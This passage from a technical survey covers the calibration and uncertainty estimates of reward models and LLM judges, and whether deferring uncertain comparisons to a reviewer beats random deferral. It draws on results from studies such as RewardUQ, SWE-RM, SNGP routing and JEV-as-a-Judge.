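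An operator needs calibration to turn costs into a deferral threshold. This is most useful when the costs change. If reviews become more expensive or the reviewer gets tired, the operator can use a calibrated model to calculate a new threshold immediately instead of collecting more labels. With a fixed review budget, the system can defer the least certain 20% of cases, for example, without calibration. Good calibration also doesn't show that the model's uncertainty ranks cases well.

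The example is extreme, since an operator who knew that every 95% verdict was wrong could just reverse them. But calibration and ranking also come apart in real models. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained reward models to judge whether a coding agent had fixed a software fault, and varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts in the training data. With two successes for every failure, the ECE was 0.080. With one success for every eight failures, it was 0.349. Over the same range, the chance that a successful attempt outscored a failed one only moved from 0.805 to 0.778. (This measures the ranking of attempts rather than of the model's own errors.)

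Improving calibration can make a model's confidence worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) compares ways of training language models to state their confidence in their answers. On familiar questions, the RLCR method lowered the ECE by 26.7% relative to the untrained models but also lowered the AUROC by 8.5%. The paper's own method improved both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. *CALIBER* (2026) found the opposite trade-off in some rival methods, which predicted failures slightly better but had higher calibration error.

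### What recalibration can repair

Calibration is often easier to fix than the ordering of cases by confidence. Temperature scaling divides every reward margin by the same number T, chosen to make the labels in a labelled dataset as likely as possible. With T = 2, a margin of 4 becomes 2, and the predicted preference probability falls from 98% to 88%. The order of the margins stays the same, so the risk–coverage curve doesn't change. A large drop in ECE after temperature scaling is therefore not evidence that the system has become better at choosing which cases to defer.

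Platt scaling multiplies the margin by a constant a and adds a constant b before applying the sigmoid. For comparisons, b has to be zero, because otherwise the probabilities for the two orders wouldn't add up to 100%. A nonzero b makes sense for a judge that estimates whether a single answer is correct, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* uses b this way. About 100 labels were enough to bring that judge to its best quality on the benchmarks.

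Such adjustments assume that the model's mistakes about its own accuracy follow one pattern. If it is overconfident about proofs and underconfident about birthday messages, a single temperature T can't correct both. Park and colleagues found that temperature scaling and two similar methods helped when a model consistently overestimated success, but these methods typically failed on harder, unfamiliar problems.

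### What happens under distribution shift

In 2023, Will LeVine, Benjamin Pikus and colleagues at Scale AI published an early test of calibration under shift, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested one open reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, on pairs of summaries. They created the shift by machine-translating the English prompts, summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, and averaged the results over the three languages.

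| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points and raised the ECE from 0.145 to 0.200. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence fell only from about 87% to 86%, so a confidence threshold would have detected very little of the drop in accuracy.

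Translating only the prompts gave a lower ECE than leaving everything in English, but accuracy also fell. On the same assumption, average confidence dropped by about six points and accuracy by two. Someone looking only at ECE would conclude that the reward model had improved.

LeVine and colleagues then inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, with increasing probability. When they lightly corrupted the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence and calibration got worse. With heavy corruption, confidence fell too, and the ECE was better than on clean text. A model with 50% accuracy and 50% confidence on pairs of random word strings is well calibrated.

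In this extreme case, low confidence would send nearly everything to the reviewer, so it is less worrying for deferral than the milder shift, which lets extra errors through. The researchers doubt that the original labels still apply to heavily corrupted text, so the fall in confidence there is easier to interpret than the fall in accuracy.

The study also tested an energy score, −log(e^r + e^r′), for detecting shifted cases. The score is high when both rewards are low, and its AUROC for telling translated responses from English ones was 0.73. This AUROC measures how well the score detects unfamiliar text, rather than wrong verdicts, and the study doesn't report how well confidence ranked the errors in any condition. It also tested only one model, far smaller than current reward models, on one task.

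The more recent *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tested a different kind of shift by fitting Platt scaling on mathematics answers and applying it unchanged to other subjects. It compared two judges built on the same language model. One, a decision model, had an extra trained layer that output probabilities for a fixed list of answers. The other used the language model's own next-word probabilities.

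| Subject | Decision model, before and after the mathematics fit | Next-word judge, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

The values are ECEs. The fit helped the decision model everywhere but made the next-word judge worse everywhere, so an adjustment that works in one subject can do harm in another. Even the decision model was badly overconfident on code. Before the adjustment, it gave 487 programs more than a 90% chance of being correct, but only 74% of them were. FuturixAI, the company behind the paper, built the decision model, so an independent test would be valuable.

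The same judge also became overconfident on mathematics problems that the policy usually failed. It gave the policy's answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but 17% were correct. On the full training set, it had been slightly underconfident. It still separated right from wrong answers well on the hard problems, with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.956 on the full set. Because its ranking was still mostly reliable but its probabilities were too high, a fixed review budget would have been safer here than a threshold calculated from costs.

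### Process reward models

This kind of overestimation is common in process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. Developers often read a step's score as the chance that the language model will reach a correct answer if it continues from that step.

Park and colleagues tested that interpretation directly. They stopped solutions at intermediate steps, had the same language model continue many times from each step, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They compared this success rate with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading open process reward model. MATH500 contains problems similar to the reward model's training data, and AIME contains harder competition problems.

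| Model solving the problems | ECE on MATH500, before and after recalibration | ECE on AIME, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.284 → 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.355 → 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.069 |

The errors were mostly overestimates, especially on AIME and for weaker solvers. This is partly because a strong model may finish a solution where a weak one fails, but the process reward model scores the partial solution without information about which model will continue it.

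To recalibrate the scores, Park and colleagues replaced the reward model's last layer and trained it to predict quantiles of the success rate. This lowered the ECE in every row, but the most impressive figure, for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, is also the least informative. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems, so a reward model that always predicted failure would probably also have an ECE close to 0.004.

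They also show how inflated scores affect a decision. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a chance C of at least one success is

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For C = 99%, the formula gives seven attempts when p is 50%, 90 when p is 5%, and a single attempt only when p is at least 99%. With the original scores, Llama-3.2-1B averaged about one attempt per problem out of a possible 64 and got 22.8% of MATH500 right. With all 64 attempts, it got 47.6%. With the recalibrated scores, it used 64% of the maximum number of attempts and got 46.2%.

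A deferral threshold fails in the same way if the reward model rarely outputs a high probability of error. Not all of the gain comes from calibration, because the recalibrated system used a deliberately cautious estimate, the 10% quantile of the success rate, while the original system used its ordinary score.

### Calibration of confidence bounds

Some reward models give a range for the preference probability as well as a single value. *RewardUQ* measures whether such ranges are honest with an expected bound calibration error (EBCE). It sorts the comparisons, in both orders, into bins by the lower bound and computes

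EBCE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · max(L_b − f_b, 0),

where L_b is the average lower bound in the bin and f_b is how often the first response actually won. If the lower bounds in a bin average 80% and the responses win 75% of the time, the gap is 0.05. If they win 90% of the time, the gap is zero, because a lower bound is allowed to be too low. Upper bounds need no separate measure, since a lower bound for one order is an upper bound for the other.

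A model can get a perfect EBCE by giving every comparison a range from 0% to 100%, so the evaluation must credit narrow ranges separately. *RewardUQ* calls a verdict confident if the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap. It reports the confident-true rate (CT, the share of all comparisons with confident, correct verdicts) and the confident-false rate (CF, the share with confident, wrong verdicts). If the system defers all verdicts that aren't confident, its coverage is CT + CF and its selective risk is CF / (CT + CF).

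A ranking score combines these rates with the accuracy w:

RS = CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw).

With α = 0, this is the share of correct verdicts that are confident minus the share of wrong verdicts that are confident. With α = 1, it is CT − CF. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2 as a compromise.

The score's idea of a good trade-off may not be the operator's. Suppose two systems each have 72% accuracy on 100 comparisons.

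| | Bold system | Cautious system |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 54 | 30 |
| Confident and wrong | 7 | 1 |
| Ranking score, α = 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Selective risk | 11% | 3% |
| Total cost, with a perfect reviewer | 109 | 79 |

The bold system has the higher ranking score, but the cautious one is cheaper at the first section's prices. The bold system becomes the better choice once a review costs more than 2. The ranking score doesn't include prices, so anyone choosing a system for deferral should look at CT and CF separately.

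### What RewardUQ found

*RewardUQ* compares four of the methods described earlier: small heads, LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout on a DPO policy and a Bayesian linear head. The researchers started from general Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. To limit compute, the researchers used the LoRA and dropout methods only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

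They tuned each method on UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. They discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01 on the validation data, then kept the setting with the highest ranking score. To see whether the results depended on the training data, they repeated the training on two other sets of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They always used RewardBench for the final test.

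No method was best in every setting. The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but trailed the small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head and the small heads use the language model's embeddings unchanged, and both did much better when built on a Skywork model. On a general model, they did worse than LoRA adapters and dropout, which also adapt the language model. These results favour the methods that need the least compute when a team already has a good reward model.

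Increasing model size brought diminishing returns. The confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence. Smaller models gave most comparisons a probability near 50% and were slightly overconfident on the rest. EBCE also rose sharply for the small heads on the general 32-billion-parameter model, possibly because of overfitting.

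Calibration did little to distinguish the methods. ECE mostly stayed below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04, while the ranking scores varied considerably. Tuning may explain some of this, because it had already removed the badly calibrated settings. The ranking score also depends on accuracy, so not all of its variation comes from differences in uncertainty.

The offset problem can also affect the reward intervals, which would make some sound verdicts unconfident, possibly more for some methods than for others.

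The researchers deliberately did not test any of these models in policy training, because training adds many other influences that would make the quality of the uncertainty harder to isolate. But this means we can't tell from their results whether the confident-false rate stays low once a policy starts optimizing its responses for high reward-model scores.

### Does miscalibration harm policy training?

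Shum and colleagues argue that it does. They compared two reward models for coding agents, A and B. Using either model to choose the best of several attempts improved the agent's success rate by almost the same amount, 4.7 points for A and 4.5 for B. But model A had about a third of model B's ECE and ranked attempts better, with an AUC 0.095 higher. In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with model A improved steadily, while training with model B became unstable and collapsed.

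Their explanation starts from the policy gradient, the training rule that makes each attempt more likely in proportion to its reward. Ideally, the reward would be 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, but the reward model supplies a score between 0 and 1. If attempts with a score of 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, training reinforces them too strongly, and this bias doesn't average out with more samples.

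A calibrated reward model can still introduce systematic bias, contrary to the argument's conclusion. For example, suppose 72% of attempts succeed and the constant model gives every attempt a reward of 0.72. The reward is perfectly calibrated, but the average update is zero, because the attempts' probabilities must add up to one and equal rewards cannot raise them all. Correct labels would instead shift the policy towards the successful attempts. To avoid bias, the score must also separate successes from failures.

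The experiments don't isolate the effect of calibration either. Models A and B learned from different mixtures of data. In a later test, a policy trained with a poorly calibrated reward model solved 15% of the command-line tasks in Terminal Bench, while one trained with the final SWE-RM solved 31.3%. But the poorly calibrated model also ranked attempts less well, and it was trained on only 5,000 examples, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM.

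*Calibrated Decision Rewards* contains a closer comparison, because its two judges share a language model, a prompt and a calibration procedure. On the policy's own answers during training, the decision model had an ECE of 0.074 and the next-word judge had an ECE of 0.141. The policies trained with them scored 76.8% and 75.5% on MATH500, respectively. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points, so roughly halving the ECE brought no clear benefit in this single run.

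The training algorithm may be one reason. It subtracts the average reward of eight answers to the same problem from each answer's reward. If a judge scores all eight answers 0.1 too high, the error cancels and doesn't affect what the policy learns. The error doesn't cancel when deciding whether to defer, because a deferral threshold compares each score with a fixed number.

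## Comparing uncertainty-based deferral with random deferral

A risk–coverage curve describes only the comparisons that the reward model decides itself. It leaves out how the reviewer handles the deferred comparisons, so the curve can fall steeply even when deferral has almost no benefit.

Suppose a reward model judges 1,000 comparisons and is wrong on 5% of the 800 easy ones and 40% of the 200 hard ones, for a total of 120 errors. Its uncertainty score separates the two groups perfectly, so deferring the hard ones lowers selective risk from 12% to 5%. But the reviewer is wrong on 38% of the hard comparisons and 1% of the easy ones, so reviewing the 200 hard comparisons removes only four errors. Reviewing a random 200, about 160 easy and 40 hard, would remove about seven.

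### Measuring the gain over random deferral

Let A₀ be the accuracy with no review, A₁ the accuracy when the reviewer decides everything, and b the share of comparisons reviewed. Random deferral has an expected accuracy of

A₀ + b(A₁ − A₀).

The gain over random deferral is the accuracy of uncertainty-based deferral at the same b, minus this figure. It can also be written as

gain = b × (D_deferred − D_all),

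where D is the reviewer's accuracy minus the reward model's, measured on the deferred comparisons or on all of them. In the example, the reviewer is 2 percentage points better on the deferred comparisons and 3.6 points better overall, so the gain is 0.2 × (2 − 3.6) = −0.32 points, or about three extra errors per 1,000 comparisons.

Deferral can also be measured by the share of the gap to full review that it closes, which is the rise in accuracy above A₀ divided by A₁ − A₀. Random deferral closes a share b on average. In the example, random deferral closes 20% of the gap and uncertainty-based deferral closes 11%. This share makes it easier to compare benchmarks where the reviewer's advantage differs in size. It becomes unstable when A₁ is close to A₀ and is meaningless when the reviewer is less accurate overall.

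To run the test, the evaluator:

1. collects the reviewer's verdict on every test comparison, without showing the reviewer what the reward model decided;
2. replaces the reward model's verdicts on the most uncertain comparisons, at several budgets, and computes the accuracy each time;
3. calculates the expected accuracy of random deferral from the formula, which avoids the luck of a single random draw;
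4. resamples whole prompts to get an interval for the gain.

Having people review every comparison may cost too much. The evaluator can instead sort the comparisons by uncertainty, divide them into ten equal groups, and have people review a random sample from each. The reviewers' average advantage over the reward model in each group is enough to estimate the gain at deferral rates of 10%, 20%, and so on.

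Reviewing the same number of uncertain and random comparisons may take different amounts of time. If uncertain comparisons take reviewers 30% longer than average, a fair test should match 100 of them with 130 random ones.

### A reward model with DeepSeek-R1 as the reviewer

Xu and colleagues compared the two deferral methods using the pairwise SNGP model described earlier. They trained it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 6,766 human comparisons. Adding the uncertainty score had little effect on accuracy, which stayed within a point of an ordinary pairwise model's on both benchmarks. They then sent every comparison above an uncertainty threshold to DeepSeek-R1. For the baseline, they sent the same number of comparisons chosen at random.

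| Benchmark | Share reviewed | Deferral by uncertainty | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (87.3% with no review, 92.3% with full review) | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench (68.0% with no review, 88.1% with full review) | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
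| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

With 44.1% of RM-Bench comparisons reviewed, uncertainty-based deferral reaches 81.9% accuracy and random deferral reaches 77.1%, a gain of 4.8 points. Full review would add 20.1 points to the reward model's accuracy. Uncertainty-based deferral adds 13.9 of those points (69%), and random deferral adds 9.1 (45%). The formula gives random deferral an expected accuracy of 76.9%, so this random draw was slightly lucky and the gain is closer to 5.0 points. On RewardBench the random draw was unlucky, and using the expected accuracy reduces the gain at the largest budget from 2.5 points to 2.2.

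The same results show how much each additional review was worth. Dividing each rise in accuracy by the extra share reviewed gives roughly the number of errors that one review removed. (The figures are approximate because the benchmark averages weight every subject area equally, whatever its size.)

| Comparisons, in order of uncertainty | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| The most uncertain 2% | 0.40 | 0.34 |
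| From there to about 10% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| From there to about 25% | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| From there to about 43% | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| All the rest | 0.01 | 0.11 |

At the first section's prices, a review is worthwhile if it removes more than 0.1 errors on average. On RewardBench, only about the most uncertain quarter of comparisons are worth reviewing. On RM-Bench, even the least uncertain half is barely worth reviewing on average. Yet Xu and colleagues used the same thresholds on both benchmarks. Comparisons with uncertainty scores between 1.30 and 1.35 were about five times as worthwhile to review on RM-Bench as on RewardBench, so the score alone doesn't determine the value of a review.

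The RM-Bench column is also nearly flat until the last row. The uncertainty score separated the comparisons worth reviewing from the rest, but how it ranked comparisons within the most uncertain 44% made little difference.

Most of the improvement on RM-Bench came from subjects where the reward model was weak and the judge strong. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5% with deferral by uncertainty and to 76.8% with random deferral. In code, it rose from 54.2% to 78.3% and 69.9%, respectively. On the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, it rose from 44.9% to 65.3% and 59.1%, respectively.

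Safety on RewardBench was the exception. With 42.5% of all comparisons reviewed, accuracy on the safety subset was 90.0% with uncertainty-based deferral and 91.6% with random deferral. With 24.1% reviewed, the figures were 89.8% and 90.2%. Some of random deferral's lead was luck, because 91.6% is higher than the 91.1% that DeepSeek-R1 scored when it judged the whole subset. By the formula, random deferral would average about 90.1% there. It is reasonable to conclude that the uncertainty score gave no benefit on these comparisons, not that it did harm. It gave a small benefit on RM-Bench's safety comparisons, where accuracy was 92.7% against 91.6% with random deferral. An operator who looked only at the overall gain of 2.5 points on RewardBench would have missed that none of it came from safety.

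The uncertain comparisons also took the judge longer. On RM-Bench, the whole evaluation at the largest budget took 3,007 seconds with deferral by uncertainty and 2,615 with random deferral. By interpolation, random deferral would reach about 78.5% in 3,007 seconds, so the gain at equal time is about 3.4 points instead of 4.8. On RewardBench, deferral by uncertainty reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random deferral took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%. These times depend partly on the judge's limit of 200 requests a minute, so the number of words it generated would be a better measure of the computation used.

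Xu and colleagues compared SNGP only with random deferral, not with the plain margin. Their results show that the uncertainty score helps identify which comparisons to review, but the margin needs no special training and might have done as well.

### What happened in policy training

They also used the router while training a policy, starting from the same Llama model. For each of 19,456 prompts, the policy wrote four responses, giving six pairwise comparisons. The training signal for each response was its average reward difference from the other three. When the system deferred a comparison, the judge's verdict, scored as 2, 0 (a tie) or −2, replaced the predicted difference.

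Language models then graded the finished policies on three benchmarks. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a policy's answers beat those of a fixed GPT-4 model, and MT-Bench scores answers out of ten. The AlpacaEval figures below are adjusted for answer length.

| Deferral during training | Share reviewed | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
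| By uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| By uncertainty | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.63 |
| By uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| Random | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.41 |
| Random | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

The differences are small. Each Arena-Hard figure has an interval of about two points either way, which is wider than the 1.7 points separating the best policy from the one trained without review. Deferral by uncertainty beat random deferral in eight of the nine pairings, which is encouraging, but these nine measurements cover only three pairs of policies. Retraining with a different random seed could easily change some of the results.

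Two of the three policies trained with random deferral did worse on Arena-Hard than the policy trained with no review, and one did worse on AlpacaEval. This may be noise, or it could come from how the system combines the reward model's verdicts with the judge's. If the reward model correctly prefers a response by 0.3 and the judge agrees, the difference becomes 2, so a review can distort the training signal without correcting anything. Random deferral would do this more often because it reviews more comparisons that the reward model already had right.

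A gain of several points in benchmark accuracy became a gain of at most a point or two in the trained policy. With only 6–18% of comparisons reviewed, benchmark gains at similar budgets were also small, between one and three points.

### A newer reviewer

DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, and stronger judges now exist. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used JEV as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 reasoning model from OpenAI, as the reviewer. JEV is a commercial decision model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. It cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgements, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra. The system ran JEV on each comparison with the responses in both orders, averaged the probabilities, and deferred to GPT-6 Astra when the larger average fell below a threshold.

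They fixed the threshold at 0.9 using 96 comparisons and tested it on 1,610 others from RewardBench and JudgeBench, a benchmark of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code questions with objectively correct answers. Later they ran the system live on two new sets, using 100 labelled comparisons from each to choose thresholds. The random-deferral column in this table comes from the formula.

| Test set | JEV alone | Share deferred | Deferral by uncertainty | Random deferral, expected | GPT-6 alone |
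|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 24.8% | 93.7% | 92.7% | 92.4% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 64.8% | 92.2% | 88.9% | 93.0% |
| PPE correctness, live (400) | 78.2% | 67.8% | 88.2% | 85.0% | 88.2% |
| JudgeBench, second set, live (170) | 70.9% | 89.4% | 94.7% | 92.2% | 94.7% |

The gain over random deferral is between 1.0 and 3.3 points. It can't be large on the last set because the system deferred 89% of comparisons, and deferring that many at random is already close to full review.

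On RewardBench, the reviewer, GPT-6, was slightly less accurate than JEV overall, but deferring to it still helped because it did better on the comparisons where JEV was unsure. It did slightly worse on the others. Wrong labels probably account for some of JEV's apparent advantage. A member of the research team checked the 29 disagreements in a sample of 400 RewardBench comparisons, without seeing the labels or the verdicts, and sided with GPT-6 on 17 and with JEV on 5. The other 7 had no clear answer.

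As with DeepSeek-R1, deferred comparisons cost more than average. The system deferred 31.5% of the 1,610 comparisons, which cost 41% as much as sending all of them to GPT-6. Li and colleagues therefore matched random deferral on expected cost instead of number of calls. On 4,850 judgements that also included checks of factual answers, a threshold of 0.9 gave 90.2% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for random deferral. They calculated this result after collecting the data and had not fixed a threshold in advance.

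They also compared the two judges by JEV's confidence, which shows where a review is worthwhile. On the 3,744 items where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. On the other 1,106 items, JEV was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%.

Li and colleagues measured an item's difficulty by counting how many of 13 other language-model judges got it wrong. Where all 13 were right, JEV and GPT-6 were both right more than 99% of the time. Where at least ten were wrong, JEV and GPT-6 were both right only 9.6% of the time, and many of those labels were questionable. GPT-6's advantage was on items between these extremes, and reached 15 points where six to nine judges were wrong. A deferral system that sent the reviewer only the very hardest items would therefore gain little.

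Some kinds of material may have no suitable judge to defer to. When judges had to check 200 general responses for false claims without reference text, JEV was right 53.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4, the strongest language model tested on them, was right 56.0% of the time. JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.498 for separating its correct verdicts from its errors, so no threshold would have helped.

JEV is a general-purpose judge, but Li and colleagues also tried an ordinary reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the first judge. They deferred to GPT-6 when the reward model's margin was below 4. On RewardBench, the system was 2.8 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone while deferring 24% of comparisons. On JudgeBench, it was 6.7 points less accurate than GPT-6 alone, even though it deferred 66%.

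That loss amounts to 18 comparisons out of 270, and all of it must come from the 91 that the reward model decided itself. The reward model therefore got at least 18 of those 91 wrong, about a fifth, whereas a margin of 4 or more implies an error rate below 2% under the Bradley–Terry formula. The system's accuracy was about 86%. Skywork's accuracy on the full benchmark was 71%, so deferring the same share at random would also have reached nearly 86%. The margin was close to useless for choosing which comparisons to defer on this benchmark, although the same threshold had worked on RewardBench.

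A similar caution applies to the JEV results. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, 7.9% of the verdicts made with at least 0.9 confidence were wrong, compared with 1.5% on the easy ones. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHIFT-JEV* that evaluations of decision models have used test data resembling the data used to set their thresholds. This was also true of the live test, whose 100 labelled comparisons came from the same sets as the rest.

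### Mistakes that the reviewer shares

If the reward model and the reviewer make the same mistake, sending the comparison for review costs money without correcting the error. No deferral rule can therefore bring the error rate below the share of comparisons that both get wrong.

On 350 JudgeBench comparisons, JEV made 75 errors and GPT-6 made 24. They shared 15 of these errors, compared with about five if their errors had been independent. Deferral still worked well because GPT-6 was right on the other 60 comparisons that JEV got wrong. A rule that always chose the correct judge when at least one was correct would reach 95.7% accuracy.

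*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, introduced in the section on uncertainty scores, reports less favourable results. The task was to grade answers, essays and conversations against written criteria. For each of seven sets of human ratings, the paper compared JEV's 12 most confident errors with the verdicts of three inexpensive language models. The language model gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 cases (96.0%), compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors were independent. That baseline used each language model's rate of giving the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct grade, so it allowed for a general tendency to grade too low. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8% of the errors.

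A better uncertainty score would hardly have helped with these errors. Even if JEV had been unsure about all of them and the system had deferred them, at most 4% of the reviewers' verdicts would have corrected them. The errors the system didn't defer were the ones the reviewers were least able to fix, so these reviewers would have found almost no errors if they had audited the undeferred cases.

In that study, a deferral system with JEV as the first judge still matched the best language-model judge at less than half its cost on seven of the nine sets tested. But with the inexpensive reviewers, it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the threshold was chosen on the test data. Beating the best single judge is a harder standard than beating random deferral. For the system to beat the reviewer, the first judge has to be right on some of the comparisons it keeps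 where the reviewer would have been wrong, and each set of ratings had at most 14 of these.

The two studies differ partly because JEV's confidence was more informative in one than in the other. Its AUROC was 0.88 on RewardBench and 0.73 on JudgeBench, but ranged from 0.49 to 0.70 on the seven sets of graded ratings. The unstated grading conventions may also explain some of the shared errors on those sets.

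Before building anything, an evaluator can measure how often the reviewer repeats the reward model's errors. The evaluator collects the reviewer's verdicts on a sample of the reward model's known errors and reports the results separately for low and high uncertainty. If the reviewer repeats nearly all the low-uncertainty errors, the operator needs a different kind of reviewer, such as one that can run code, look up facts or consult a person, rather than a better uncertainty ranking.

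### Reviews spent on human disagreement

Human review may not reduce errors on comparisons that have no clear answer. Suppose a reward model assigns a 50% preference probability to each of 200 comparisons, of which 100 resemble the mathematical proofs from the first section and 100 resemble the birthday messages. The reviewer is right on 95% of the proofs and agrees with the label on half of the birthday messages. The margin is the same for both groups, so using it to allocate 100 reviews would send about 50 to each group and remove 22.5 errors on average. A score that measured only epistemic uncertainty would allocate all 100 reviews to the proofs and remove 45 errors on average.

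This is why Xu and colleagues based deferral on SNGP's measure of distance from the training data, not on the margin. But the two kinds of uncertainty have proved hard to separate, as an early study of language reward models showed.

In 2022, Gleave and Irving tested whether uncertainty could save human effort in training a reward model, which is active learning rather than deferral. Their algorithm repeatedly drew 16 unlabelled comparisons between summaries and asked for the human label on the one it rated most useful, until it had 4,096 labels. One method chose the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%, and another chose the one on which an ensemble disagreed most. A third picked a random ensemble member and chose the comparison with the highest reward predicted by that member. Over five training runs each, none of the methods was significantly better than choosing at random.

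The reward models' probabilities matched the observed frequencies reasonably well, including on news articles when the training data came from Reddit, so poor calibration didn't explain the failure. Other possible explanations are that the ensemble's disagreement was a bad measure of epistemic uncertainty, that the rule for turning disagreement into a choice was bad, or that all the comparisons were about equally informative, in which case no method could beat random choice.

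Human labels couldn't settle this, because when a label contradicts a prediction, either the prediction was bad or the annotator had an unusual preference. Gleave and Irving therefore built an artificial annotator, which they called an oracle labeller:

1. They trained one reward model on the full set of human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth.
2. They drew new labels at random from those probabilities. If the oracle gave a summary a 60% chance of being preferred, it received the preference label 60% of the time.
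3. They trained an ensemble on a subset of the comparisons with these labels.
4. For each test comparison, they measured the difference between the ensemble's probability and the oracle's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.
5. They calculated the rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's disagreement.

The design removes the noise in human preferences from the measurement. If the oracle and the ensemble both assign a 60% probability to one response being preferred, the error is zero, even though a single label would favor the other response 40% of the time. Any remaining error comes from what the ensemble has failed to learn, which its disagreement is supposed to measure.

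The correlation between ensemble disagreement and error was weak, rising from 0.25 with three ensemble members to 0.36 with 42. At 0.36, disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. Larger models did slightly better. Gleave and Irving concluded that active learning failed largely because the uncertainty estimates were poor. The selection rule was a less likely cause, because selecting for disagreement had worked in earlier research on simulated robots and Atari games.

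This result doesn't rule out deferral. If an ensemble assigns 90% where the oracle assigns 60%, its error is large by this measure, but it still chooses the right summary and needs no review. The models were small by today's standards, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the study covered only summaries. Its data were also unusually noisy. The main reward model agreed with the human labels on only 62% of test comparisons, so many of those labels must have been hard for any judge to predict much better than chance.

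Gleave and Irving suspect that choosing the least confident comparisons failed because it favours the ones people disagree on. Deferring by the margin has the same weakness.

To measure how much of the review budget goes to comparisons on which annotators disagree, the evaluator needs several human labels for each deferred comparison, or a reviewer who can declare a tie. The evaluator can then calculate the gain over random deferral separately for comparisons on which the annotators agreed and those on which they split. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 72 confident errors were on items with several raters, and the raters had disagreed in 62 of those cases. Because annotators also disagree on comparisons where the model is confident, changing the threshold is unlikely to avoid disagreement altogether.

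### Deferring on the expected benefit

All of these systems use uncertainty as a proxy for the benefit of a review, but a system can also predict the benefit directly. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, did this for reward-model training data, where a person or, more cheaply, a language model can label each comparison.

They collected about 10,000 comparisons with both kinds of label and trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after learning from any given mixture of the two. Their router, HyPER, chooses the mixture with the highest predicted performance. It sends comparisons to people based on their predicted effect on the finished reward model, not on whether a model was unsure about them.

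Reward models trained on the chosen mixture did 7–13% better on RewardBench than models trained only on human labels or only on model labels. When the reward models selected the best of several responses, the improvement on other benchmarks was 2–3%. Since the mixture beat human labels alone, a human label wasn't always better than a model label, and sending more cases to people would sometimes have made the reward model worse.

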